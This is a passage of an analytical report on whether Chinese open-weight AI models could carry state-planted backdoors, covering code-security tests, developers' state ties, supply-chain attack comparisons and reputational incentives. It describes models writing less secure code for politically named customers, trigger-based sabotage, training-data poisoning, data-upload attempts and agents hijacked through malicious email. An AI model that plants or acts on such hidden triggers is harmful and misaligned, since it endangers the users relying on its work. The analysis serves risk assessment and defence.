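Booz Allen's refusal results contradict each other. The firm asked the models to build tools aimed at China, such as a detector for the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon, and similar tools aimed at Russia. This is a sensible design because a model that refuses all military work should refuse both. The firm writes that every Chinese model accepted the tasks aimed at Russia and refused those aimed at China "in all cases", and that the pattern held across "all five vendors", which would have to include Anthropic. Yet its chart shows no refusal rate above 80%, and two below 10%. Only one of the five models is American, so at least one Chinese model must have refused fewer than one task in ten. Booz Allen may have meant that each model refused each China-related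 task at least once. Two of the tasks, a whistleblowing app and a messaging tool for Uyghurs, also have no Russian counterpart on its list.

Booz Allen writes that the models "did not generate backdoors", referring to the programs they wrote. Those programs did contain ordinary flaws of the kind attackers can exploit. The finding is reassuring about the code, but it doesn't rule out a hidden trigger in the models' weights that the 27 descriptions failed to set off.

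### Qwen3-Coder and the newer models

The October 2026 test of Qwen3-Coder, which Luria describes, has the cleanest design of the code studies. His company, Hirundo, repeatedly asked the model to build the same web service, with accounts, logins and storage for each user's private text, and changed only the phrase that named the customer. The model built 190 apps for each named customer. The testers ran the finished apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits, so the result didn't depend on an AI grader.

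| Customer | What the testers counted | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contractor | Apps that at least one attack broke into | 70% | 59% for a Chinese defence contractor |
| US defence contractor, with an instruction to write secure code | Apps that at least one attack broke into | 74% | 59% for a neutral customer |
| Hong Kong democracy group | Apps that let any user read everyone's private text | Nearly half | About a third for a neutral customer |

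With 190 apps each, the two contractors would show a gap this large by chance about one time in 40. The Chinese contractor is also a much better control than an unnamed customer, because both contractors work in defence. But anoni.net points out that Hirundo tested one small model on one task, and chose it because it had shown the clearest gap of 11 tasks in a smaller trial. The result therefore shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is in everyday programming. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication.

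After Hirundo retrained the model to remove its political alignment, the three gaps were no longer significant. In another comparison, the retrained model still wrote less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo attributes this remaining effect to the type of organisation. A trace from Booz Allen's study suggests how that could happen. Asked for air-defence software, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against helping with military work, but helped anyway and wrote unusually buggy code. The rule was not specific to China or the United States. General caution about weapons might therefore look like hostility to an American defence contractor, though this is only one example.

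The effect doesn't seem to extend to every Chinese model. Booz Allen found no change in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the coding company Cognition saw no such effect in its own Kimi-based model or in other newer models. Neither result is conclusive, and Cognition had a commercial interest in its finding, but both suggest that Moonshot's models may lack a weakness that testers found in Alibaba's and DeepSeek's. If so, a buyer can't tell whether a coding model has the problem just from knowing that it is Chinese.

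Cognition found another fault in Kimi, reporting that K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse because of human-rights concerns. The figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast because Cognition counted only tasks that other models refuse. In one surveillance scenario, K2.7 complied in all eight attempts, while Cognition's own SWE-1.7 refused in all eight. Eight attempts are enough to show a large difference in that scenario. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that started from K2.7, so later training must have produced the difference. Cognition concludes that such risks "aren't inherent to open models", and for a buyer, the company that last trained a model can matter as much as the one that first trained it.

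### A direct search for backdoors

Thorbecke cited the Swedish Defence Research Agency as finding no technical backdoors in DeepSeek. This agency is separate from the psychological defence agency that funded the study of ten companies. The research agency's findings on political content match those of the other studies, and they do not support the suspicion of sabotage.

The agency still wanted public bodies to do their own security analysis first, which implies it didn't regard its examination as final clearance for every setting. The result also covers only DeepSeek. A finding about one Chinese model, good or bad, doesn't automatically apply to others such as Qwen or Kimi.

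The number of prompts limits what any search of this kind can find. CrowdStrike's run was the largest in the code studies, at 30,250 prompts per model, but it would have had at most a one-in-four chance of seeing anything as rare as the upload attempt that Cohere caught. Studies that compare averages are good at finding small, frequent differences, but they can miss the kind of large, rare difference that a competent saboteur would want.

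### Why an average gap is weak evidence of intent

The political gap is the best established of these differences. Academics, a US government body and private companies have all found it, using different questions and grading methods. It is widest when models are prompted in Chinese and on subjects Beijing censors, but its size is uncertain and varies widely between models. The evidence for the code gap is weaker, since single companies found it in particular models and it appears to be absent from others.

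After CrowdStrike published its results, the Republican congressman Darin LaHood told Politico they showed that the Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". CrowdStrike, however, thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training a model towards one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. A model that learns to treat "Falun Gong" as bad may do bad work when the phrase appears, even if nobody planned it. The same bias appeared, often more strongly, in one of DeepSeek's smaller, Llama-based versions of R1.

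Whether a gap is evidence of a plan depends on how much more likely the gap would be if there were one:

odds of a plan after seeing the gap = odds before × P(gap | plan) / P(gap | no plan)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a gap like Qwen3-Coder's would appear in 60% of models whose developers planted it and 40% of models that only went through political training. The ratio is 1.5, so a buyer who initially put the chance of planting at 2% should raise it to about 3%. Only a gap that ordinary training would rarely produce could change the estimate much, and China's content rules make political training nearly universal among the leading Chinese developers.

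The pattern would also be ineffective as sabotage. Qwen3-Coder's apps for the Chinese defence contractor were open to attack 59% of the time, so a saboteur would have left Chinese defence firms almost as exposed as American ones. The triggers are easy to find, because they are the names a suspicious tester would try first. Removing the political alignment closed the gap between the two contractors, which suggests a side effect more than a separate, deliberately hidden fault. An intelligence service might choose a weak and erratic effect because it would be deniable. Test scores can't rule that out, but they would look much the same if nobody had planned the effect.

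A flaw that recurs in the same form and that only its author can exploit, like the chosen points in Dual_EC, would be better evidence of intent. Training records that paired the names of American agencies with deliberately broken code would prove it. The evidence that political slant is intentional comes from China's published rules, not from the size of any gap between Chinese and American models.

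An app that lets every user read everyone else's private text is unsafe whatever caused the fault, so a company about to ship the code doesn't need to settle the question of motive. It can test for the fault using prompts that include its own name.

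## How far individual Chinese developers are tied to the state

Premise 5 requires Chinese developers to have similar ties to the state. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report of November 2026, the chairmen treat them as one group, writing, "Increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing." Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, including start-ups, university laboratories and large technology companies. They conclude that state support contributed substantially to the success of these models but was not the only cause.

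Six companies give a fair idea of the range of ties to the state: Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax (maker of the companion app Talkie) and Tencent (owner of the messaging service WeChat).

### Willingness to help and the ability to refuse

A developer might plant a backdoor because its managers want to help the state, or because they can't safely refuse. Military and police contracts are mostly evidence of willingness. A company that sells to the army wants to keep it as a customer, and its staff are used to the army's requests. Public investment and cheap computing matter more to whether a developer can refuse, since a laboratory that loses money can't easily defy the public investors that keep it running.

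A special management share, often called a golden share, is usually only about 1% of a subsidiary, but it can carry the right to appoint a director or veto some decisions. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a fund under China's internet regulator had bought such a share in an Alibaba media subsidiary, and that officials were discussing one in a Tencent subsidiary. The Alibaba purchase was meant to control online content, and it gives the state little direct say over how engineers train Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.

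Communist Party organisations could affect a company's willingness and ability to refuse official requests, because they give officials a channel into the company and subject some of its staff to Party discipline. But their presence hardly distinguishes one company from another, since Party rules call for a branch wherever at least three Party members work, and the Company Law requires companies to accommodate it. Alibaba and Tencent have had Party committees for years, and any start-up with hundreds of engineers probably employs three members. It would be more useful to know whether the Party secretary influences product decisions, but outsiders rarely find out.

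Travel limits can stop individual engineers from leaving the country to avoid an order. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. At about the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that technology companies refused to meet a visiting American delegation, which observers read as a sign of Beijing's new approach. The delegation arrived as Washington was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models, so the companies may also have had their own reasons for refusing.

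### Owners and public money

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek’s success* (2025) lists two state-backed Beijing investors and funds from the cities of Chengdu, Hangzhou and Zhuhai among Zhipu's backers. A state-owned company in Zhuhai invested 500 million yuan (about $70 million), according to Caixin Global (2025). Shanghai's state funds joined in the summer of 2025. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms* reports that Zhipu had by then raised more than 3 billion yuan of state capital since March.

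None of this money gave the government investors control of the company. Digitimes put the founders and their allies' share of the votes at about 37% in April 2025, before the company listed in Hong Kong. These investors were rival cities, each hoping to host a national champion, and they would need to coordinate to act as a single owner.

State customers may have been a stronger tie than state shareholders. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* draws on the prospectuses for both companies' January 2026 listings. In the first nine months of 2025, telecoms companies, most of them state-owned, supplied 13.6% of Zhipu's revenue from on-premise work, which means installing models on customers' own machines. Other public-sector clients supplied another 29.4%. But on-premise work fell from 84.8% of total revenue in the first half of 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026, according to Z.ai's *Interim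 Results Announcement* (2026).

If the mix of on-premise customers stayed the same, on-premise sales to the public sector fell from about 36% of Zhipu's revenue to 6%. These sales fell only from roughly 70 million yuan to 55 million, but sales of cloud access grew from 29 million to 825 million. Some of the new cloud customers may also be public bodies. Still, Zhipu could now lose its on-premise public clients without losing much revenue, which was not true in 2025.

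Zhipu's finances also leave it exposed to the state, since China's largest banks are state-owned. It lost 2.07 billion yuan in those six months, more than twice its revenue, and its bank loans more than tripled to 2.2 billion yuan.

The House committees claim that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with the help of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The claims about state funds and shareholders fit Zhipu well. They fit MiniMax less well, because ChinaTalk found that it had courted less government money. Subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent were major investors in MiniMax, and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund put $65 million into its share offering. The claim about subsidised computing is harder to check. MiniMax rents its computing from suppliers in China and Singapore, and Zhipu's five largest suppliers in 2025 were all cloud companies,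 but a list of suppliers doesn't show whether the state paid part of the bill.

DeepSeek's official owner is a partnership in Ningbo, according to CyberScoop's account of an earlier House report. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company and built it with money from his hedge fund. Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies with shareholders around the world, and Tencent's largest shareholder is the Dutch investment company Prosus.

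Some of these companies also own stakes in others. Alibaba's accounts showed a stake of about 36% in Moonshot in early 2024, and Tencent has invested in Zhipu. A buyer who rejects Alibaba's Qwen and chooses Moonshot's Kimi instead may not realize that the two developers are linked, although a minority stake doesn't give Alibaba's engineers access to Moonshot's training runs.

### Contacts with the army and the security services

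The most serious allegation concerns Zhipu. According to an annex to the House report, described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), people associated with the 1st Bureau of the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees believe the bureau's work includes signals intelligence and cyber espionage. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company. If they use that phrase as American intelligence agencies do, they consider the information plausible but not corroborated well enough for a firmer judgement. They do not say what the visitors discussed, and IANS adds no independent evidence of the visits.

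If the visits took place, advice on running a Zhipu model is a likelier subject than backdoors. The committees write that the US standards agency identified a Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and a cyber-espionage bureau would have an obvious use for it. Such advice would put the bureau's targets at greater risk, but it wouldn't endanger a company that uses GLM to sort invoices. The visits would, however, give the bureau contacts at Zhipu if it later wanted something else.

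Zhipu is tied to the state in a different way, by regularly giving it useful information about software vulnerabilities. By its own account, the company had used its models to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in other people's software by the end of June 2026, and it submits them to national databases, including CNNVD. The American security company Recorded Future reported in 2017 that the Ministry of State Security runs CNNVD. Zhipu keeps unrepaired flaws out of its public ledger, but an intelligence service that saw the submissions could exploit them before they were repaired, as it could with flaws reported under China's vulnerability rules.

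An older link, through Zhipu's founders, is weaker. In September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, accused the China General Technology Research Institute of funding academic work to strengthen the ministry's espionage. China called the accusation fabricated (Stan, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*, 2026). *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four Zhipu founders had worked on a project the institute helped to fund between 2018 and 2021. The project proposed AI that would mine social media for emerging events and for links among people, but Bloomberg did not report that anyone had deployed it. MI5 also linked the institute's projects to more than 100 academics with British ties, and accepted that some may not have known the institute was involved. The same could be true of Zhipu's founders,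 who did not respond to Bloomberg.

Army procurement notices in the House report name models from five of the six companies. An October 2024 notice specified Zhipu's GLM for a military office network. A July 2026 notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range and called for support for "intelligent attack". Other notices specified both Qwen and DeepSeek for a command system, and either model for helping to write medical records.

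These notices show what army units wanted to buy, but the committees identified no live operation that used DeepSeek. The army can download an open-weight model like anyone else. A project from May 2026 required DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to work on an internal network with no internet access. A contractor could arrange this without telling the developers. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama, but this was not evidence that Meta worked for the army.

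A contract with the developer itself would be stronger evidence of ties to the state. By that measure, some American laboratories have closer documented ties to their own military, since in 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A Chinese developer has also been accused of helping its military directly. In November 2025 the Financial Times described a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese army against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba denied them.

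### What the American lists establish

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and several related companies on its Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to send a listed company goods or technology covered by export controls. The listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading Zhipu's GLM models.

According to the law firm Thompson Hine, officials can add a company to the Entity List without first proving their case in court. They need only reasonable cause to believe that it is involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote (Federal Register, 2025), so a company can stay listed after the reasons for listing it no longer apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions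 to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) attributes the decision to the companies' role in advancing China's military modernisation through AI research, which could mean working on a weapons programme or publishing a paper. Zhipu replied that it had always promoted safe and transparent AI, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies". According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), 48 of the entities added in June 2026 are subsidiaries of companies already on the list. The Pentagon also added Alibaba that month. Tencent has been on the list since 2025 and has been trying to get removed, according to Fortune (2026). NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* notes that the list now includes well-known companies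 that the state doesn't own and that few people would place in the defence sector. Listed companies can't get US defence contracts. Morrison Foerster (2026) advises the Pentagon's suppliers to check that they buy nothing from listed companies, and warns that Treasury sanctions could follow.

The Pentagon can list a company as a Chinese military company even if it doesn't belong to the army. The law also covers "military-civil fusion contributors", which can include companies that take part in certain government technology programmes. The Pentagon doesn't have to present public evidence, as The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* points out. Tencent called its listing "a mistake". Companies can challenge a listing in court. In 2021 a judge suspended the phone maker Xiaomi's designation under an earlier law because the evidence, which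 included an award to its founder, was weak. In September 2025 another judge upheld the drone maker DJI's listing, though he rejected some of the Pentagon's reasons for it.

Diplomacy seems to affect when the Pentagon lists companies. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cites reports that the Pentagon had proposed adding Alibaba in October 2025. The Pentagon posted a list that included Alibaba in February 2026, withdrew it within minutes, and published a new one in June, a month after a summit between the US and Chinese governments. Two chipmakers that the February version would have removed were back on the June list, according to The Wire China, although their military ties presumably had not changed between the two versions.

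Absence from the Pentagon's list proves even less, because that list covers only companies that operate in the United States. A laboratory that just uploads files from Hangzhou might fall outside it even if it works for the Chinese army. A listing is some evidence that American officials saw signs of military use, but inclusion on either list is not a finding that a company altered its models.

In the table, "not known" marks missing evidence, which is different from a clean record.

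| Developer | Owners and public money | Special shares or travel limits | Army interest in its models | US lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Digitimes, April 2025: founders' group has 37% of votes; TMTPost, 2025: over 3 billion yuan of state capital | Not known | IANS, November 2026: notice naming GLM (October 2024); alleged visits (to August 2026) | Federal Register, January 2025: Entity List |
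| DeepSeek | CyberScoop, 2025: Ningbo partnership; public money not known | The Information, March 2025: parent held some passports | IANS, November 2026: cyber range (July 2026) | The Wire China, 2026: lawmakers had sought a Pentagon listing |
| Alibaba | Fortune, June 2026: shares trade in New York; public money not known | Financial Times, January 2023: special share in a media subsidiary | IANS, November 2026: command system (January 2026) | Fortune, June 2026: Pentagon list |
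| Moonshot | Alibaba's accounts, 2024: Alibaba held about 36%; public money not known | Not known | IANS, November 2026: internal network (May 2026) | Not known |
| MiniMax | ChinaTalk, January 2026: less government money than Zhipu | Not known | IANS, November 2026: internal network (May 2026) | Not known |
| Tencent | Prosus, 2025: largest shareholder; public money not known | Financial Times, January 2023: special share under discussion | Not known | House Select Committee on the CCP, December 2025: on the Pentagon list since January 2025 |

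### Judging each company or all of them together

Zhipu has investors from five city governments, has done public-sector work and has an alleged link to a cyber-espionage bureau. MiniMax, by contrast, earns most of its money from consumers, many of them abroad. If such ties affect how likely a developer is to cooperate in sabotage, a buyer has reason to judge the two companies separately.

Researching a developer's ties to the state changes a buyer's decision only if those ties move the probability of a backdoor across the buyer's break-even point. The buyer in the earlier example, with $200 million at risk, breaks even at 0.5%. Suppose, with invented figures, that the prior probability is 2% for a closely tied developer and 0.4% for a distant one. The buyer should then reject the first and accept the second, even without an audit. If the distant developer's prior is instead 1%, the buyer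 should reject both, so the research into shareholders doesn't change the decision.

People who prefer to judge Chinese developers as a group argue that present ties matter little, because officials could give any of these companies an order tomorrow. They are largely right that the companies could not refuse. All six are based in China, where none could count on an independent court. MiniMax's two subsidiaries in Singapore give it little protection while its managers and engineers live in Shanghai.

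A state order can't change a model file that someone has already downloaded, so for open weights, the ties that matter are those the developer had while training that version. A visit to Zhipu in August 2026 can't have affected GLM-4.5, which the company released in 2025. The risk of a later order matters much more for a hosted service and for a buyer who installs every new release.

An agency also needs people who will carry out an order and keep it secret. If its officers already know a company's managers, they can approach fewer strangers, which lowers the risk of a leak. In the earlier formula for the prior, close ties can therefore raise both the chance that the state gives an order and the chance that the developer delivers, even if the state has the same power to compel every company. An intelligence service might instead choose the company with the cleanest reputation, because foreign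 ministries are more likely to install its models. That would narrow the difference between Zhipu and MiniMax but probably not reverse it, since a secret operation is harder to run in a company where the service has no contacts.

This half of premise 5 is partly right. A developer's country is a good indication of whether the developer could refuse a state order, but not of whether it would want to help or already works with the security services.

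Judging companies one at a time is hard in practice because the evidence is uneven. Zhipu and MiniMax both published prospectuses, so they can be compared fairly, but most of Moonshot's row in the table is blank. A buyer who took the blanks as good news would be rewarding secrecy. It would be more sensible to assume that Moonshot is about as tied to the state as the average Chinese developer until it discloses its investors and public contracts, and then to adjust for what they show.

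## Whether published weights would suit a state planning sabotage

Premise 2 is that the Chinese state would find it worthwhile to order planted behaviour. An intelligence service that wanted to damage foreign computer systems could hack them, recruit an insider or tamper with ordinary software. The premise is therefore plausible only if published weights offer something these methods don't. Two attacks on ordinary software show what a saboteur would gain and lose by choosing weights.

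### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In 2020 the intruders put malicious code into a file that SolarWinds shipped in its updates. On a customer's machine the code stayed dormant for about two weeks, then gathered information about the system and connected to the attackers' servers. The attackers then chose which customers to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the tainted update and that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100. Nine US federal agencies were among the victims. Many of the other customers never installed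 the update or, as The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* explains, ran it on isolated networks where the code couldn't reach the attackers' servers.

XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in many versions of Linux. The programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows an attacker who used the name Jia Tan and spent more than two years doing useful work for the project. People using other accounts pressed its exhausted volunteer maintainer to share control. The Intercept (2024) reported that they had no online presence beyond those brief exchanges. In February 2024 Tan released a version with a backdoor that would let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in, then urged Linux distributors to adopt it. When a testing tool reported errors in the hidden code, Tan shipped a corrected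 version within five days. The developer Andres Freund found the backdoor less than five weeks after its release. In a message that TechTarget quotes, he wrote that the tainted versions had by then reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux.

| What the attacker needed | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | Open-weight model on the buyer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way into a trusted product | A break-in at the company | Two years of volunteer work | Perhaps only an order to the developer |
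| Delivery to the right targets | Updates to nearly 18,000 customers, then a choice among them | Adoption by Linux distributors | Wide reach, but users decide who runs it |
| News from the target | Infected machines reported back | Unnecessary, since the attacker could try any server within reach | None from an isolated machine |
| A way to give orders later | The attackers' own servers | Hidden commands sent to the target | The trigger must appear in something the model reads |
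| A way to fix mistakes | Further updates and extra malware | A corrected version two weeks after the original | A new release, which users may never install |

### What the saboteur gives up on release

A state that can give a developer orders needs neither the break-in nor the years of volunteering. But once the weights are public, the state has almost no control over what happens to them. Anyone can download the model, and the organisations an intelligence service most wants to enter are among the most likely to refuse it, as the Pentagon has with DeepSeek.

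The state doesn't learn who is running the model. Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, passes on the researcher Nathan Lambert's point that weights alone can't reveal anything to their creators. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists five conditions that must all hold for a backdoored model to steal data: the model has access to a secret, the trigger appears, the model has authority to act, the network lets data out, and the thief can receive it. Sabotage doesn't require a way to send data out, but the model must have permission to damage something important, and the victim must be unable to recover quickly.

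A planted behaviour also loses value over time. Buyers may train the model further, which can weaken the behaviour, and they replace the model when a better one comes out. If half of the copies in use were retired each year, an eighth would remain after three years, and the state wouldn't know who had them. The state could have the developer plant the behaviour again in each new release, but each time an engineer would have another chance to disclose it and an auditor another chance to find it. If each release carried a 5% risk of exposure, the risk over six releases would be about 26%.

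The SolarWinds attackers stayed hidden for months partly because they left more than 99% of their potential victims alone. A model that misbehaved everywhere would be much easier to catch. If 10,000 organisations each had a one-in-10,000 chance of noticing, the chance that at least one noticed would be 63%. A narrow trigger lowers that risk, but it limits the attack to situations the saboteur foresaw before release. Every downloaded copy also preserves the evidence, so researchers could examine a 2026 model in 2036 with better tools. Matsuoka adds that the trigger is a weakness shared by all copies. Anyone who discovered it could use it, including against Chinese companies running the same model.

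### Easier ways to do the same damage

A hosted service avoids most of these problems. Its operator can see which account sent each request, can change one customer's answers temporarily, and doesn't have to release the weights for investigators to study. If the Chinese government wanted to attack a particular customer through Moonshot, Moonshot's servers would be much more useful than the published weights of Kimi K3.

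Flaws in existing software also let an attacker choose victims. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in its email server software, Exchange. The flaws put about 400,000 customers at risk. According to GAO, the White House attributed operations that used them to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. These hackers didn't need a Chinese supplier or any help from Microsoft. A recruited employee can be even more precise, because someone who works at a power company knows which controls matter and can confirm that the damage happened.

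Even an attacker who wants to reach people through AI models has simpler options than publishing sabotaged weights. The security consultants on AI Security Ops' podcast *Are Foreign Open Weight Models a Security Risk?* think the bigger risks often lie in unsafe file formats, fake download pages and the software that runs the model. A state could also influence a model's training without controlling its developer. According to *AI Integrity*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek-R1 learned from, which gave users a way round the model's safety rules. He worked alone, which suggests that influencing a model through public training data takes fairly few resources.

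The destructive attacks that Matsuoka collects spread through ordinary software. In July 2025 an attacker inserted an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, and only a syntax error stopped it from running. That November researchers identified a self-spreading program that had infected 796 software packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads in total. It was designed to destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data. No backdoor has been confirmed in a released model's weights, as one would expect if attackers had easier options, but this could also be because malicious code is easier to find than a backdoor in weights.

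### Models that can act

The argument that published weights are a poor tool for sabotage is strongest for a model that only writes text on an isolated machine. But companies increasingly use models as agents, which read incoming messages, run commands and hold passwords. A trigger could reach thousands of these agents through an email or web page, and those with internet access could send information back to the saboteur. This would give the saboteur some of the advantages the SolarWinds attackers had.

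Matsuoka compares several ways of deploying the same compromised model. A local chatbot with no tools could mislead its user but couldn't delete anything. A group of agents with shared memory, common credentials and broad permissions could all fail at once, and could destroy the backups too if they had access to them. Many deployments lack good precautions. Researchers examined 82 public configurations of OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, and found that none had turned on its sandbox, the kind of protection that stopped Qwen3.8's upload in Cohere's test.

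The number of possible victims has also grown quickly. Chinese models went from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, according to Fedasiuk. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, have used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Just Security points out that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor, so an organisation that bans Chinese models can still depend on code they generated. Removing a Chinese model from a product can take months, according to the House Homeland Security Committee report.

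Even an isolated model can be used for sensitive work. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face investigated its break-in, it ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and identify which credentials the intruder had touched. Nothing suggests that GLM gave the company misleading results, but a model built to overlook certain intruders could have done serious harm there without sending any data to China.

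Sequoia Capital argues that the risk of a dormant backdoor may be acceptable in many consumer applications but not in defence, intelligence or critical infrastructure. It also says that users depend on a cycle of upgrades, in which each new Qwen or Kimi replaces the last. This weakens the objection that models soon go out of use, because a customer who replaces one Qwen with the next gives Alibaba another chance to deliver a backdoor.

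Given these replies, weights are a more plausible tool for sabotage than they were when most models were used only for chat, but much still depends on what access the buyer gives the agent. A saboteur could do little with an agent that has read-only access, no internet connection and no control over backups. An agent that can delete a company's files is dangerous even if nobody has tampered with its weights, because an outsider can hijack it with a malicious email.

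### Passing sabotage off as a mistake

Weights do offer a saboteur one advantage, deniability. In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote had serious flaws even when the prompt wasn't sensitive, so one more faulty login check would not stand out. By contrast, the malicious code in Orion and XZ Utils would be hard to pass off as an accident once someone had read it.

The XZ attacker could hide their identity, but the backdoor was clearly deliberate. A developer that published a sabotaged model under its own name could still blame the model's behavior on a fault in training, and outsiders without the training records would struggle to prove otherwise.

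A developer can dismiss one flawed program as an accident more easily than a pattern of them. Published weights don't change, so investigators who suspect that a certain phrase triggers sabotage can repeat the same request with and without it. Suppose the phrase raises the share of flawed programs from 19% to 60%. Fifty attempts with the phrase would produce about 30 flawed programs, and fifty without it would produce about 10. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, though the developer could still deny having planned it.

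Sabotage that passes for an ordinary mistake is deniable but also less useful, because reviewers and automated scanners look for such mistakes and criminals can exploit them too. The saboteur would have to find out where the faulty program was running and whether the flaw had survived testing. A secret key like the one in Dual_EC would keep criminals out, but it would be much harder to explain as an accident.

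### Chosen targets, crises and public opinion

Published weights are usually a poor choice for sabotaging a chosen target. They become more attractive when the target is publicly known to use a particular model. Fedasiuk notes that Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as its foundation, so a hostile intelligence service would at least know whom it could reach. A stolen password or a flaw in Microsoft Exchange would still give it more control.

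Published weights are better suited to disruption in a crisis, because the attacker may want many organisations to fail at once and may need the attack to work only once. The Institute for Progress's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* warns of an activation phrase that could make AI systems suddenly refuse requests or target allies. This is the strongest case for premise 2, but a military planner would have reasons to hesitate. Nobody could rehearse the attack on the real systems, and the crisis might come after most copies were no longer in use. The attack could also hit any Chinese companies or army units running the same model, unless the developer tied the trigger to something like a language or a country, which would be easy to guess.

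Published weights are best suited to slowly influencing opinion, because slanted answers need no trigger and no connection to China. Just Security argues that as Chinese models enter search engines and office software, Beijing's version of history "becomes the global default," but it doesn't measure how much such answers change people's opinions. The state also doesn't need to give a secret order, because its published content rules already produce the slant.

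Beijing's stated aim is wide adoption. The House committees report that China's State Council directed the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy described a strategy of cheap exports that would make users dependent. Sharma likewise describes the plan as giving away the weights to "own the dependency". Sabotage would risk undermining that strategy, because foreigners who discovered it might stop installing the models.

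This suggests that the second factor in the earlier formula, the chance that the state gives the order, is low but not zero, at least for weights that people download. The chance probably rises as more companies let agents act without supervision, because sabotage could then do more damage.

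## Whether commercial interests deter developers from planting backdoors

Even if Beijing wanted a backdoor in a published model, the developer would have a commercial reason not to plant one, because customers who found out might never come back. Premise 3 of the argument from origin is that this reason would not be strong enough. Its strength depends on how much the developer could lose and on whether someone has ordered it to plant the backdoor or only tempted it to.

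### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask why a firm would keep a promise that no court enforces. Their answer is that future sales work like a bond, which the firm forfeits if it cheats. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they buy, but a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period. Managers care only about money. If honesty earns a profit H in every period, cheating earns C once, and r is the interest rate, the firm stays honest when

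H / r > C / (1 + r)

At an interest rate of 5% a year, cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times a year's honest profit.

If competition pushes the price down until it only just covers costs, an honest firm has no future profit to lose, so it cheats. Customers therefore have to pay more than that to keep the firm honest. Chinese models appeal to foreign buyers partly because they are cheap, and thin margins leave their developers with less future profit to lose. But the relevant margin is the one over costs the firm could still avoid, which don't include money already spent on training. A company can therefore report a loss, as Zhipu does, and still have a lot to lose if future sales fall.

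Klein and Leffler assume that cheating always comes out. A hidden backdoor might not, so the condition needs a probability. Let V be today's value of the future profit that exposure would destroy, e the chance of exposure, and G the gain from cheating. A firm that is only tempted stays honest when

e × V > G

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects to earn $400 million a year from foreign customers, which is worth $4 billion today at an interest rate of 10%. An intelligence agency offers it $100 million to plant a backdoor. If the chance of exposure is 50%, the expected loss is $2 billion and the developer refuses. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is only $40 million and the developer profits by accepting, as it would at any chance below 2.5%. Exposure after five years would also reduce the loss to about $2.5 billion in present value, because the developer would keep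 the profits earned until then.

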